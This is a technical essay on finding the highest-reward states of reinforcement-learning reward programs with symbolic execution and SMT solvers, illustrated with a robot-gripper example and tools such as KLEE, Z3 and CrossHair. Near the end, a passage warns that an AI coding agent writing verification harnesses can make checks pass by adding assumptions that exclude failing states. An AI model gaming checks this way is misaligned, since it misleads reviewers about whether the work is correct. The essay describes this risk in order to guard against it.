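# Finding the states that maximize a reward program with symbolic execution and SMT solvers

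## Reward programs, execution paths and solvers

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. A reward program is the code that computes the reward from a state, and often also from an action and the next state. Because it is ordinary code, software engineers' bug-finding tools also work on it. Two of these, symbolic execution and SMT solvers, can search a reward program for the states that score highest, and can sometimes prove that no state scores above a given bound.

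In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. At each step the agent observes a state x and chooses a control u, and the reward program returns r(x, u). Training increases the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. For grasping, the basic reward was one if the brick was above the table and zero otherwise.

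Other reward programs are more complex. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to grade code that a language model writes in the programming language Q. The program runs the code on up to five test cases. The reward is the fraction that pass, plus 2.0 if all of them pass, so four passes out of five score 0.8 and five out of five score 3.0. Language models also write reward programs. *RF-Agent* (2026) prompts a model to act as a reward engineer and suggests a function of the form `compute_reward(object_pos, goal_pos)`.

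Training favours whatever behaviour collects the largest sum of discounted rewards, whether or not the programmer intended it. If the code gives a high reward in a state the programmer never considered, training pushes the agent towards that state. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) mentions a grid world with a door in which badly set rewards may give an under-trained agent an incentive to stay away from the door permanently. It therefore helps to know, before training starts, the maximum reward a program can return and which states produce it.

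### A gripper and a cube

The program below scores a robot gripper that should pick up a cube. Its inputs are the distance d from the gripper to the cube (0 to 2 metres) and the height h of the cube above the table (0 to 1 metre).

```python
def reward(d, h):
    r = -d
    if d < 0.05:        # grasped
        r = r + 2
    if h > 0.2:         # lifted
        r = r + 10 * h
    if h < 0.02:        # resting on the table
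        r = r + 3
    return r
```

The program discourages small lifts, even though each line looks reasonable. The last bonus, for example, might be there to stop the agent from knocking the cube about before it has a grip. With the gripper right at the cube (d = 0) and the cube on the table, the program returns 5. Raising the cube by ten centimetres lowers the score to 2, because the resting bonus has gone and the lifting term has not started. The score exceeds 5 again only once the cube is more than 30 centimetres up. An agent that explores small lifts will mostly find that they reduce its reward, and it may well settle for holding the cube on the table.

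With two inputs and three `if` statements, a patient reader can find this by hand. The methods in question do the same bookkeeping mechanically.

### Paths and path conditions

A path is one sequence of branch outcomes through a program, such as "grasped, lifted, not resting" in the gripper program. Its path condition is the formula over the inputs that is true exactly when the program follows that path.

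Symbolic execution finds the paths by running the program on symbols instead of numbers. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) is still the standard account. Here the run starts with the symbols d and h and a path condition that contains only the stated ranges, 0 ≤ d ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1. The first line stores the formula −d in r. At the first `if`, d could be below 0.05 or not, so the execution forks into two copies. One copy adds d < 0.05 to its path condition and changes r to −d + 2, while the other adds d ≥ 0.05 and leaves r unchanged. The copies continue independently, and each forks again at the second `if`.

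At the third `if`, a copy that has already recorded h > 0.2 cannot also have h < 0.02, so it skips the resting bonus without forking. The gripper program therefore has six paths, rather than the eight that three `if` statements could give. The path for grasping and lifting ends with the path condition d < 0.05 and h > 0.2 (plus the ranges) and the result r = −d + 2 + 10h.

King pointed out that every completed path in the tree has at least one ordinary input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. The six path conditions therefore divide the rectangle of possible inputs into six regions that do not overlap, and inside each region the reward is a single formula with no branches.

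### Fifteen or twelve

The gripper's reward is at most 15, the sum of the maximum values of its terms, which are 0 for −d, 2 for the grasping bonus, 10 for the lifting term and 3 for the resting bonus. No input reaches 15, because the lifting term requires a height of one metre to reach 10 and the resting bonus requires a height under two centimetres.

We can instead bound r separately on each path. If h is above 0.2, the resting bonus doesn't apply, so r is at most 0 + 2 + 10 = 12. Otherwise, the lifting term doesn't apply, so r is at most 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. The true maximum is 12, at d = 0 and h = 1.

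A path-sensitive analysis keeps track of which branches can occur together. The reward does stay below 15, but if the program's author had promised that it never exceeds 13, the term-by-term sum would produce a false alarm that someone would have to investigate. In a program with forty bonuses and penalties, many of which exclude each other, I would expect the sum to be nearly useless.

### What a solver answers

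An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automates reasoning like the case split above. It is designed to decide whether any choice of values makes a given formula true. The theory fixes what the symbols in the formula mean. For example, the formula 0 < h and h < 1 has solutions in the theory of real numbers, such as h = 0.5, but none in the theory of integers. Other common theories cover arrays, strings, floating-point numbers and the fixed-width sequences of bits that processors work on.

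A solver gives one of three answers, which Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) define in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, the reference for the common input language of these tools. On the gripper program they look like this:

- **Satisfiable.** Ask for an input on the grasped-and-lifted path with r > 11. The solver has found a solution, and on request it prints the values, say d = 0.01 and h = 0.95. Such concrete values are a witness. Anyone can put them into the original program and see it return 11.49.
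- **Unsatisfiable.** Ask for any input in the ranges with r > 12. The solver has established that there is none.
- **Unknown.** The search was inconclusive, because the solver ran out of time or memory, or because its methods are incomplete for the kind of formula it received. This answer says nothing about whether a solution exists.

Most solvers find these answers using two components, a SAT solver and a theory solver. *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs* (Sebastiani and Tomasi, 2014) describes the usual scheme. The solver first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, here G for d < 0.05, L for h > 0.2 and T for h < 0.02. The SAT solver then finds an assignment to these variables using only the logical structure of the formula. It might make G, L and T all true, since that would give the highest reward. The theory solver checks the inequalities themselves,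 finds that h > 0.2 and h < 0.02 conflict, and returns only that pair. The SAT solver records the clause "not L or not T", which rules out every later assignment where both are true. The loop ends when an assignment passes the arithmetic check, which gives a witness, or when no assignments remain, which means the formula is unsatisfiable.

In the gripper program, that one recorded clause is the whole difference between 15 and 12.

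### One run and every input

Running the program at d = 0.3 and h = 0 returns 2.7, but this test establishes the reward at only one point. Even with many tests, some regions are easy to miss. The region where the gripper is at the cube and the cube is resting on the table takes up 2.5% of the range of d and 2% of the range of h, or one input in 2,000, so a thousand uniformly random tests will all miss it about 60% of the time. Random testing is even less effective on real programs. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) opens with a short C function that fails only on particular combinations of two integers. Each integer can take 2³² values, so random inputs will almost never trigger the failure.

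Even if a million tests never return more than 11.99, a bonus somewhere between the sampled points could still push the reward to 14. If the solver reports that "r > 12" is unsatisfiable, then no d and h in the stated ranges give a reward above 12. The same method can be used to prove other claims about all inputs, because a claim holds for every input exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. One asks the solver for a counterexample, and the claim is proved if the solver shows that none exists. The proof covers only the stated ranges. If the simulator lets the cube reach a height of 1.5 metres, the reward there is 17.

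King presented symbolic execution as something between testing and proof, since each symbolic run stands for a whole class of ordinary runs. He also noted that if a program has finitely many paths and a written definition of correctness, exploring every path is the same process as proving the program correct. The gripper program, with six paths and a bound of 12, is such a case.

No tool can settle such questions for every program. Given any program P, one could write a reward program that runs P and then returns a million. The reward can reach a million exactly when P halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program halts is undecidable in general. Conditionals are an obstacle as well as loops, since King observed that deciding which way an `if` can go is impossible in general even for quite modest languages.

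Neither problem arises in the gripper program. It has no loops, and on every path it only adds inputs, multiplies them by constants and compares them with constants. Solvers have procedures for this kind of arithmetic over the real numbers that always reach an answer given enough time.

### Where the tools came from

King and his colleagues at IBM began work on a symbolic execution system, EFFIGY, in early 1973. It handled only integers. At a fork it stopped, and the user chose a branch by typing "go true" or "go false". It could also explore the tree of paths automatically, up to a limit on the number of statements. It found eleven complete paths through a binary search of a five-element array. Theorem proving was the limiting factor. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, credit later progress in SMT solvers with making symbolic execution practical, but they count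 nonlinear arithmetic among the problems that remain hard.

KLEE did more than any other tool to show what had become possible. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler reported in *KLEE* (2008) that they ran it on 452 programs, totaling more than 430,000 lines of code, and found 56 serious bugs. Three of these were in the GNU Coreutils, the command-line utilities of many Unix systems, and had gone unnoticed for over 15 years. For each bug, KLEE solves the path condition and prints a concrete input that developers can run on the unmodified program to reproduce the failure.

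An ordinary SMT solver may return any input that satisfies its constraints, which is enough for finding a bug but usually not for analyzing a reward program, where the aim is to find the input with the highest score. Work on solvers that look for the best solution goes back to about 2006, but according to Sebastiani and Tomasi, most of the early systems minimized costs over true-or-false variables, such as a sum of penalties for broken rules. The gripper program needs a solver that can also optimize over numeric variables, because its term 10h varies continuously with the height. Sebastiani and Tomasi found no earlier SMT solver that could minimize a cost over arithmetic variables, and presented a first version of their own in 2012.

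Two more systems followed in 2014. One aim of Li, Albarghouthi and colleagues in *Symbolic Optimization with SMT Solvers* was to find the run of a program that uses the most energy, which is similar to finding the input with the highest reward. Bjørner and Phan's *νZ* added the commands `maximize` and `minimize` to Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research. Until then, Z3 users had written their own optimization loops around the solver. The first example in *νZ* maximizes x + y over the integers, given x < 2 and y − x < 1, and the solver returns 2, with x = y = 1. For the gripper program, the term to maximize is r, and the answer is 12.

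## Stating the question and translating the code

A solver works on formulas, so before it can search a reward program, someone has to write the program as a formula and state which inputs count. A mistake here is easy to overlook, because the solver still returns a correct answer, only about a different program. In SMT-LIB, the gripper program looks like this (`ite` stands for "if, then, else"):

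```
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const h Real)
(define-fun r0 () Real (- d))
(define-fun r1 () Real (ite (< d 0.05) (+ r0 2.0) r0))
(define-fun r2 () Real (ite (> h 0.2) (+ r1 (* 10.0 h)) r1))
(define-fun r  () Real (ite (< h 0.02) (+ r2 3.0) r2))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 d 2.0) (<= 0.0 h 1.0)))
```

The Python code overwrites r several times. A symbol in a formula can have only one value, so the translation gives each new value of r its own name. The last line gives the input ranges.

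### Four queries

The broadest question is how high r can go, which is written `(maximize r)` in Z3. A number M is the maximum if the lines above are satisfiable with r = M but not with r > M.

Often it is enough to check a stated bound B instead of computing the exact maximum. For example, the programmer may have written in a comment that the reward never exceeds 13, or the training script may divide every reward by 13 to keep it from exceeding 1. To check the bound, one adds the constraint r > B, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no input breaks it. This is usually faster than computing the maximum, since the solver can stop at the first input that breaks the bound.

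A conditional bound adds a description of behaviour that should not score well. The question "Can r exceed 5 without a grasp?" becomes d ≥ 0.05 and r > 5. The threshold of 5 is the reward for holding the cube on the table, which an empty gripper presumably shouldn't exceed. The query is satisfiable, for instance at d = 1 and h = 1, where r is 9, and the reward without a grasp can reach 9.95, at d = 0.05 and h = 1. This happens because the lifting term doesn't depend on the grasp, so the program rewards a cube that the arm has knocked a metre into the air. Computing the overall maximum doesn't reveal this problem, because its witness has the cube in the gripper.

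Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, had an error that such a query would find. In one environment, a cart balances a pole, and the program adds a bonus, `healthy_reward`, while the pole stays up. Before version 5, the program gave the bonus on every step, even when the pole was down, according to the version history in Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*. For the old code, "the pole is down and r > 0" is satisfiable. The error probably had little effect, since the episode ends when the pole falls.

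The fourth query compares two sets of states. Does some unintended state beat every intended one? Say the intended states are those where the gripper holds the cube above 20 centimetres, and the unintended ones are those without a grasp. Writing r(d, h) for the program's result, the query is:

∃ d, h: d ≥ 0.05 and ∀ d′, h′: (d′ < 0.05 and h′ > 0.2) → r(d, h) > r(d′, h′)

with the usual ranges on all four variables. The "for all" (∀) is a quantifier, and it makes the problem harder. Solvers have complete methods for quantified linear arithmetic over the reals, but on quantified formulas with products of variables they often return "unknown". Two maximizations avoid the quantifier. The maximum over the intended states is 12 and the maximum over the unintended states is 9.95, so the answer is no. This is equivalent to the formula as long as each set contains a state that attains its maximum.

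A weaker question is whether an unintended state beats *some* intended one, which needs no quantifier. The formula contains two copies of the program, with separate inputs, and a constraint that the first reward is higher. The gripper program fails this test because the batted cube scores 9, while a cube that the gripper holds 30 centimetres up scores 5. An agent early in training may never have held the cube higher than that, so the weaker comparison can matter more for learning than the strong one.

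### Which inputs count

Without the constraint 0 ≤ d, the gripper program has no maximum. The solver can set d = −1000, which makes r larger than 1,000, because nothing else in the formula requires d to be nonnegative. This witness is obviously impossible, but others can be ruled out only by considering the robot's physical limits. If the gripper can reach only 80 centimetres above the table, its distance from the cube is at least h − 0.8. The earlier witness, with the cube one metre up and the gripper right at it, therefore cannot occur. Adding the constraint d ≥ h − 0.8 lowers the bound from 12 to 10.45, which the reward approaches as h nears 0.85 and d nears 0.05.

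A range that is too narrow is a harder mistake to notice than one that is too wide, because the solver returns "unsatisfiable" instead of a witness that someone can inspect and reject. The gripper program's range for h, for example, starts at 0, the surface of the table. If the arm knocks the cube onto the floor, h is perhaps −0.75. That is less than 0.02, so the program adds the bonus of 3 for a cube resting on the table, and keeps adding it for the rest of the episode. No query with 0 ≤ h can find this state.

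Separate ranges are also not enough when variables depend on each other. Many environments describe an angle by its cosine x and its sine y. Both lie between −1 and 1, but x = y = 1 is impossible because x² + y² must equal 1. A reward of x + y has a true maximum of about 1.41, but a solver given only the two ranges returns 2. Simulators also often store an object's orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers w, x, y and z whose squares add up to 1. The cosine of the object's tilt is then 1 − 2(x² + y²). If x and y vary independently between −1 and 1, this expression can reach −3, although a cosine can't be below −1. Adding the missing equation rules out these impossible states but requires nonlinear arithmetic.

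Some inputs are values that the program stored on earlier steps. For example, programs often reward progress with `prev_d - d`, the distance on the previous step minus the current distance. If both distances can take any value between 0 and 2, the maximum is 2, which requires the gripper to cross the whole workspace in one step. If the gripper moves at most five centimetres per step and the cube stays still, the two distances differ by at most 0.05, so the maximum is 0.05. But adding this constraint can hide a bug. If the code does not reset `prev_d` between episodes, and one episode ends with the gripper 1.8 metres away and the next starts at 0.3 metres, the agent receives a reward of 1.5 without making any progress. The constraint excludes this case, so it should apply only to steps after the first in each episode.

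Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one line requires h > 0.2 and another, written for a different variable and pasted in, requires h < 0.1, no inputs remain and every bound holds trivially. Running the solver on the assumptions alone before trusting any "unsatisfiable" result reveals the contradiction. Preferably, the solver is also asked for one input on each branch.

Even with correct assumptions, a witness may be a state that the agent cannot reach, because the formula describes the reward program and its inputs but not whether any sequence of actions leads to that state.

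### A bound from the documentation

Gymnasium's Pendulum environment has a reward short enough to check by hand. The agent applies a torque to a hanging pendulum and should swing it upright and keep it there. With θ for the angle from upright, the documentation of Gymnasium gives the reward as

r = −(θ² + 0.1 · speed² + 0.001 · torque²)

and states that it lies between −16.2736044 and 0. The angle runs from −π to π, the speed from −8 to 8, and the torque from −2 to 2. No term in the brackets can be negative, so r is at most 0, and it equals 0 when the pendulum stands upright and still with no torque. For the minimum, all three squares should be as large as possible. They contribute π² ≈ 9.8696044, 0.1 · 64 = 6.4 and 0.001 · 4 = 0.004, which add up to 16.2736044, as documented.

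Here, adding up the extremes of the separate terms gives the exact minimum and maximum, because the three terms use different variables and no branch excludes any combination of their values. The same method overestimated the gripper's maximum. An episode lasts 200 steps, so its total undiscounted reward lies between about −3,255 and 0.

The documented reward range holds if the queries r > 0 and r < −16.2736045 are both unsatisfiable. The last digit allows for rounding in the printed figure, and the squares need the methods for nonlinear arithmetic. The choice of input range matters here too. The documentation also gives the range of speeds at the start of an episode, −1 to 1, and a query that used this range would appear to prove that the reward never falls below about −9.97. The angle in the formula is normalized. If the translation left out the normalization and let the pendulum wind up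 two full turns, θ² alone would reach about 158.

The agent observes x = cos θ and y = sin θ rather than θ itself, so a query written in terms of the observations needs the equation x² + y² = 1 and a way to recover θ from x and y.

### From source code to formula

Translating six lines into SMT-LIB by hand is easy. For longer programs, tools do the translation, and the choice of tool depends mostly on the programming language. KLEE runs LLVM bitcode, the intermediate code that compilers such as Clang produce from C and C++. CBMC, a bounded model checker, takes C. ESBMC, which began as a fork of CBMC in 2008, takes C, C++, Python, Rust, Kotlin and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. It comes with models of most C standard library functions, according to Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2020), in *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs*.

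Symbolic PathFinder does the same job for Java. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the code that computes a reinforcement learning environment's next state and reward. In one example, a mouse in a room gets a reward of 0 for finding the cheese, −1000 for stepping into the trap and −1 otherwise. The paper uses the path conditions to divide a continuous state space into regions, so that learning algorithms for finitely many states can work with it. A search for the maximum reward would start from the same path conditions, although the paper does not look for maxima.

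Most reward programs are in Python, and two tools accept Python directly. ESBMC parses the source, infers types, and converts the program into an intermediate form with loops and branches. It then executes that form symbolically and, as its ESBMC developer documentation describes, gives each assignment a fresh name before it writes the formula, just as in the hand translation above. The program needs type annotations. A check that the gripper's reward never exceeds 13 could look like this:

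```python
import random

def reward(d: float, h: float) -> float:
    ...                                # body as before

d: float = random.uniform(0.0, 2.0)
h: float = random.uniform(0.0, 1.0)
assert reward(d, h) <= 13.0
```

Running this file in ordinary Python performs one random test. ESBMC treats `random.uniform` as returning any number in the range, so the same assertion covers all inputs. ESBMC's *Supported Features* also lists `__ESBMC_assume`, which adds constraints relating inputs to each other, and `__ESBMC_cover`, which checks whether a condition can hold at a given line. `__ESBMC_cover` is convenient for conditional bounds and for finding contradictory assumptions.

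ESBMC has limited support for NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. According to ESBMC's *Limitations*, it treats arrays as plain lists, without shapes, multi-dimensional indexing or broadcasting (NumPy's rules for combining arrays of different shapes), and `np.sin` and `np.sqrt` return constant placeholders. If a program computes the reward −√(x² + y²) with `np.sqrt`, the translated reward is the same number everywhere, so whether a bound holds depends only on that number. Rewriting the expression with Python's `math` module avoids this problem, since ESBMC supports `math.sin`, `math.exp` and `math.hypot`. PyTorch, which many GPU-based reward programs use for arithmetic, is not on the list of supported modules.

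CrossHair runs the Python function itself. CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* explains that it calls the function with objects that behave like numbers but contain Z3 expressions. Adding 1 to an object containing x produces a new object containing x + 1. An `if` needs a definite true or false, so CrossHair uses Z3 to check which outcomes are possible. If both are, CrossHair picks one at random, adds it to the constraints for this run, and tries the other in a later run. The user writes ranges and bounds in the function's docstring, for example `pre: 0 <= d <= 2` and `post: _ <= 13`, where the underscore stands for the result.

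CrossHair is under active development, and the latest version in its *Changelog*, 0.0.111, added support for Python 3.15. The *Changelog* also lists an experimental `search` command that looks for the inputs that score best on a chosen objective (the first of the four queries). The command prints the best inputs it finds but doesn't prove that no others are better. For most runs, CrossHair treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. It also tries infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity) as inputs. In the gripper program, a NaN input violates any upper bound, because the result is also NaN and every comparison with NaN is false. Stating a range for the inputs excludes NaN for the same reason.

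CrossHair cannot follow calls into packages written in C, such as NumPy, according to its *Plugins*. For each function called from such a package, the user has to supply either a Python reimplementation or a contract, which states what the function requires and what its result satisfies. PyTorch also does its arithmetic in compiled code, so its functions need a reimplementation or contract too.

Array code usually needs rewriting by hand. A distance between two points in space becomes the square root of a sum of three squares, `np.clip` becomes two `if` statements, and `np.where` becomes one `if` per element. Reward programs for GPU simulators often compute rewards for thousands of copies of the environment at once, with one array row per copy. If no row affects another, translating the calculation for a single row is enough. This condition fails if, for example, the program subtracts the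 average reward of the whole batch.

### Calls outside the program

Many reward programs call a physics simulator to check whether two objects touch, or use a neural network to detect a successful grasp in a camera image. Bailey and Nicholas list modelling such external components among the core difficulties of symbolic execution, since a poor model leads to false assumptions or missing paths. One could translate the neural network exactly. In a common type of network, each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, which takes one `if` per unit. A network with 10,000 units then adds 10,000 branches to a program that may have had ten.

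The usual alternative is to replace the call with an arbitrary value from a range. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, f(s) is the result of the call, and Q(s, v) is the reward the program computes with v in place of that result, then R(s) = Q(s, f(s)). As long as f(s) always lies in the chosen range, any upper bound on Q over that range is also an upper bound on R. So if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for Q(s, v) > c with v in the range, no state has a true reward above c.

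A "satisfiable" result may not hold for the real network. Suppose the program adds 4p, where p is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the gripper is holding the cube. If p can take any value in that range, the solver can return a state where the gripper is a metre from the cube and p = 1. This witness is spurious if the network never makes that mistake, but if it does, the witness reveals the kind of flaw that a trained agent would exploit. Finding out requires running the network on an image that matches the state.

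After such a replacement, comparing upper bounds does not show which group of states has the higher maximum. If the solver finds upper bounds of 14 for the intended states and 11 for the unintended ones, the true maximum for the intended states could still be 9. To show that the intended states have the higher maximum, one needs the upper bound for the unintended states and an intended state that scores more than 11 when the original program runs on it.

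Repeated calls can also produce spurious witnesses. Suppose a program adds 2 if `touching()` is true and, some lines later, adds 3 if `touching()` is false. If each call gets its own arbitrary value, both bonuses can apply and the program seems to return 5. The translation should use one value for both calls, as long as nothing moves between them. Since version 0.0.96, CrossHair has allowed functions passed as symbolic arguments to return different results for the same arguments, which suits clocks and random number generators but not a contact sensor.

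Ghaffari and colleagues give each random draw in the reward program a fresh symbol, and ESBMC likewise allows any value in the draw's range. Maximizing over these symbols gives the reward for the luckiest possible draws, whereas training responds to the average reward over draws.

The guarantee fails if the range omits values the real function can return, or if the real call changes variables that the replacement doesn't. ESBMC replaces whole blocks of low-level Solidity code in this way, and its *Limitations* page for Solidity warns of both spurious counterexamples and missed real ones. The opposite choice is to fix the call's result at a value recorded from an ordinary run. Any witness is then closer to an actual run, but an "unsatisfiable" result holds only for that value.

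### Testing the translation

The simplest test is to run the original program and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results. Random inputs catch gross errors. To catch subtler ones, one should also use the solver to generate an input for every path (six for the gripper program) and add inputs exactly on the thresholds. Suppose someone translated `d < 0.05` as d ≤ 0.05. The two versions differ only at d = 0.05, which random tests will almost never hit. But the highest reward without a grasp would rise from 9.95 to 11.95, because the condition d ≥ 0.05 would then include a state that receives the grasping bonus.

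If the hand translation is itself a Python function, CrossHair's `diffbehavior` command can search for inputs on which it differs from the original. In the example from CrossHair's *The Details*, two functions that delete item i of a list look equivalent, but CrossHair finds that they differ when i is −1. According to the same page, finding no difference doesn't guarantee equivalence. One user reported that the command printed "All paths exhausted, functions are likely the same!" for two programs that behaved differently. In one of them, a method of the object passed to the function added 4 instead of 2. It is safer to pass the state as plain numbers than as an object.

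The tools' own translations can also be wrong. Before version 0.0.111, CrossHair computed 0 to the power 0.0 as 0, where Python gives 1. The same version fixed a bug in comparing modified arrays that had led CrossHair to confirm contracts that had counterexamples. ESBMC's introductory Python example assigns `random.random()`, a fraction between 0 and 1, to two variables annotated as `int`, and ESBMC reports a division by zero for the values 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁷. That failure requires both values to become the integer 0, as they would in C. Python doesn't convert values to match annotations, so with these two numbers the program takes the other branch and never divides by the second one. Python can still divide by zero here if both draws are exactly 0, but the reported witness doesn't cause it. Rerunning every witness in the original program reveals mismatches of this type, but it can't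 reveal a translation that leaves out high-scoring states, so the comparison on ordinary inputs is also necessary.

Language models can now write the harness, which is the code that sets up a check's inputs, assumptions and assertion. For example, ESBMC has a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with commands for verifying and auditing a program. The harnesses can be wrong, and the most dangerous mistakes produce no error. An agent that tries to make verification succeed can always do so by adding an assumption that excludes the failing states. A reviewer should therefore read the assumptions first and test whether they exclude any state recorded in real training runs.

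### Reward machines with explicit conditions

Writing the reward as formulas from the start avoids much of the translation. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and transitions that tracks which parts of a task the agent has completed. In the standard form, a separate piece of code, the labelling function, detects events such as "the robot is in the left office". That code contains the branch conditions, so someone would have to translate it too.

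*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Each transition has a fixed reward and a guard, which is a formula over the environment's state. The paper restricts the guards to linear arithmetic over real numbers, which solvers can always decide. In its running example, a robot on an office floor earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting the left inner office, then visiting the right one, and then returning to its starting point. The machine's current state is another remembered value, like `prev_d`, but it has only a few possible values and is explicit in the notation.

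Krug and Neider require that every input satisfy at least one guard and that no input satisfy two guards leading to different states. A solver can check both conditions by searching for an input that violates either one. The second condition, as stated, doesn't cover overlapping guards that lead to the same state with different rewards, so the solver should check for those too.

If each transition has a fixed reward, one can find the highest reward for one step by checking the transitions from largest reward to smallest and stopping at the first whose guard is satisfiable. The gripper program doesn't fit this notation, because −d and 10h vary while the same guard holds. If each transition could have a formula instead of a number, the program would become a machine with one state and six guards, the six path conditions.

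## Symbolic execution, one maximum per path

Symbolic execution finds the gripper program's six path conditions mechanically. The tool keeps a list of unfinished copies of the execution. In the description by Baldoni and colleagues, each copy consists of the next statement to run, a symbolic store with the current formula for every variable, and the path condition so far. For the gripper program, the list starts with one copy, whose store holds the symbols d and h and whose path condition contains only their ranges. The tool then repeats these steps:

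1. Pick an unfinished copy and read its next statement.
2. At an assignment, substitute the stored formulas into the right-hand side and save the result. If r is −d, the statement `r = r + 2` changes it to −d + 2.
3. At an `if`, substitute in the same way to get a condition c. Then send the solver two feasibility queries, one for the path condition with c and one for the path condition with "not c". If both are satisfiable, fork the copy. If only one is, continue on that side.
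4. At a `return`, record the path condition together with the formula for the returned value, which is the result formula.

When the list is empty, the solver maximizes each result formula under its path condition. The largest of these maxima is the maximum of the whole program, because every allowed input follows exactly one path. If path i has the condition πᵢ (including the ranges) and the result formula rᵢ, then

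max r(d, h) = maxᵢ max { rᵢ(d, h) : πᵢ(d, h) }

If a feasibility query returns "unknown", the tool has to keep the copy, since the maximum might lie on that path.

### The gripper program's table

The gripper program needs 14 feasibility queries: two at the first `if`, four at the second (two for each copy) and eight at the third. Two of them are unsatisfiable, which leaves six of the eight combinations of branch outcomes.

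| Path | Path condition | Result formula | Maximum | Witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasped and lifted | d < 0.05, h > 0.2 | 2 − d + 10h | 12 | d = 0, h = 1 |
| Lifted, not grasped | d ≥ 0.05, h > 0.2 | 10h − d | 9.95 | d = 0.05, h = 1 |
| Grasped and resting | d < 0.05, h < 0.02 | 5 − d | 5 | d = 0, h = 0 |
| Resting only | d ≥ 0.05, h < 0.02 | 3 − d | 2.95 | d = 0.05, h = 0 |
| Grasped only | d < 0.05, 0.02 ≤ h ≤ 0.2 | 2 − d | 2 | d = 0, h = 0.1 |
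| None of the three | d ≥ 0.05, 0.02 ≤ h ≤ 0.2 | −d | −0.05 | d = 0.05, h = 0.1 |
| Grasped, lifted and resting | d < 0.05, h > 0.2, h < 0.02 | 5 − d + 10h | infeasible | none |
| Lifted and resting | d ≥ 0.05, h > 0.2, h < 0.02 | 3 − d + 10h | infeasible | none |

The second row is the knocked cube, whose reward of 9.95 breaks the rule that the reward should not exceed 5 without a grasp. The earlier conditional query also found this case, but someone had to think of that query, whereas the table lists the maximum for every path.

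The table also shows how an assumption changes the comparison between paths. Assuming the gripper's reach is limited (d ≥ h − 0.8) lowers the bound for a grasped cube to 10.45, as before, but a knocked cube can still score 9.8, at d = 0.2 and h = 1. The advantage of grasping shrinks from 2.05 to 0.65.

A rule whose condition doesn't match the program's branches needs another round of maximization. For example, checking the limit of 5 only for cubes below half a metre requires adding h < 0.5 to each path condition. The reward in the second row then stays below 4.95, and the rule holds.

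The closest published match to this method maximizes a program's cost instead of a reward. *Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) lets the user mark any variable in a Java program as its cost. The tool collects the path condition and the cost formula, and passes both to Z3 with the `maximize` command. The paper's example adds up the absolute values of an array's elements. On the path where both elements of a two-element array are positive, the cost is s₁ + s₂, and with inputs between −100 and 100, Z3 returns 100 for each. The other three paths also reach 200, for example with −100 and −100. A single maximization over the whole program would return only one of these four input pairs.

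### How KLEE explores paths

KLEE follows the same procedure on compiled C code, one instruction at a time, and often has many unfinished copies at once. When Cadar and colleagues ran it on Coreutils with a gigabyte of memory, the number of unfinished copies peaked at 51,385 for the average program. To fit in memory, the copies share every object that they haven't changed.

The order of exploration affects the table only if time runs out before every path finishes, in which case it determines which rows are missing. According to its documentation, KLEE alternates by default between two orders. One selects mainly copies that are likely to reach new code. The other starts at the root of the tree of paths and picks a side at random at each fork until it reaches an unfinished copy. Under the second order, a loop that produces thousands of copies can't take up all the time, because together they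 are only one side of some earlier fork. The documentation also lists depth-first search and several weighted random orders, but none of them gives priority to copies in which a chosen variable, such as r, is high.

Solver queries took 92% of the running time before Cadar and colleagues optimized them. Two of their optimizations work especially well together. The first splits constraints into independent groups that share no variables. In the gripper program, KLEE can then ignore the path condition's constraints on d when it checks whether h > 0.2 is possible. The grasped and ungrasped copies therefore send identical queries about h, so only eight of the 14 queries are distinct. The second optimization caches earlier answers. Once the solver has found that h > 0.2 and h < 0.02 conflict, KLEE can treat any larger set containing both as unsatisfiable. If h = 0.5 solved an earlier query, KLEE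 tries it on the next one before calling the solver.

On Coreutils, splitting alone left the average number of queries at 13,717 but reduced the running time from 300 to 166 seconds. The cache alone reduced the queries to 8,174 and the time to 177 seconds. Using both reduced the queries to 699 and the time to 20 seconds. Both are still available as options in KLEE's *Solver Chain*, which can use STP or Z3 as the underlying solver.

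Splitting can help with maximization too. On the grasped-and-lifted path, no constraint connects d and h, so the solver can maximize 2 − d and 10h separately and add the results. Adding the reach limit d ≥ h − 0.8 connects the two variables, so the solver can no longer maximize the terms separately.

KLEE writes out one test case for each finished path, whether or not it found a bug there. Anyone who wants the table above has to watch for three things:

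- **The test case is an arbitrary input on its path.** For the second row it might be d = 1.5 and h = 0.3, which scores 1.5. The maximum needs a separate step. Alternatively, an assertion such as `r <= 5` at the end of the program makes KLEE check the bound for every input on each path.
- **KLEE can leave out paths that reach no new code.** Cadar and colleagues used this setting in their experiments. Two test cases are enough to take both sides of all three `if` statements in the gripper program, and neither has to be the knocked cube.
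- **Standard KLEE doesn't support symbolic floating-point numbers.** It considers a single set of floating-point values on each path, as Liew, Schemmel and colleagues explain in *Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* (2017). They describe two extensions that add the missing support. One can also rewrite the gripper program in whole millimetres and thousandths of a point, at the price of covering only those states.

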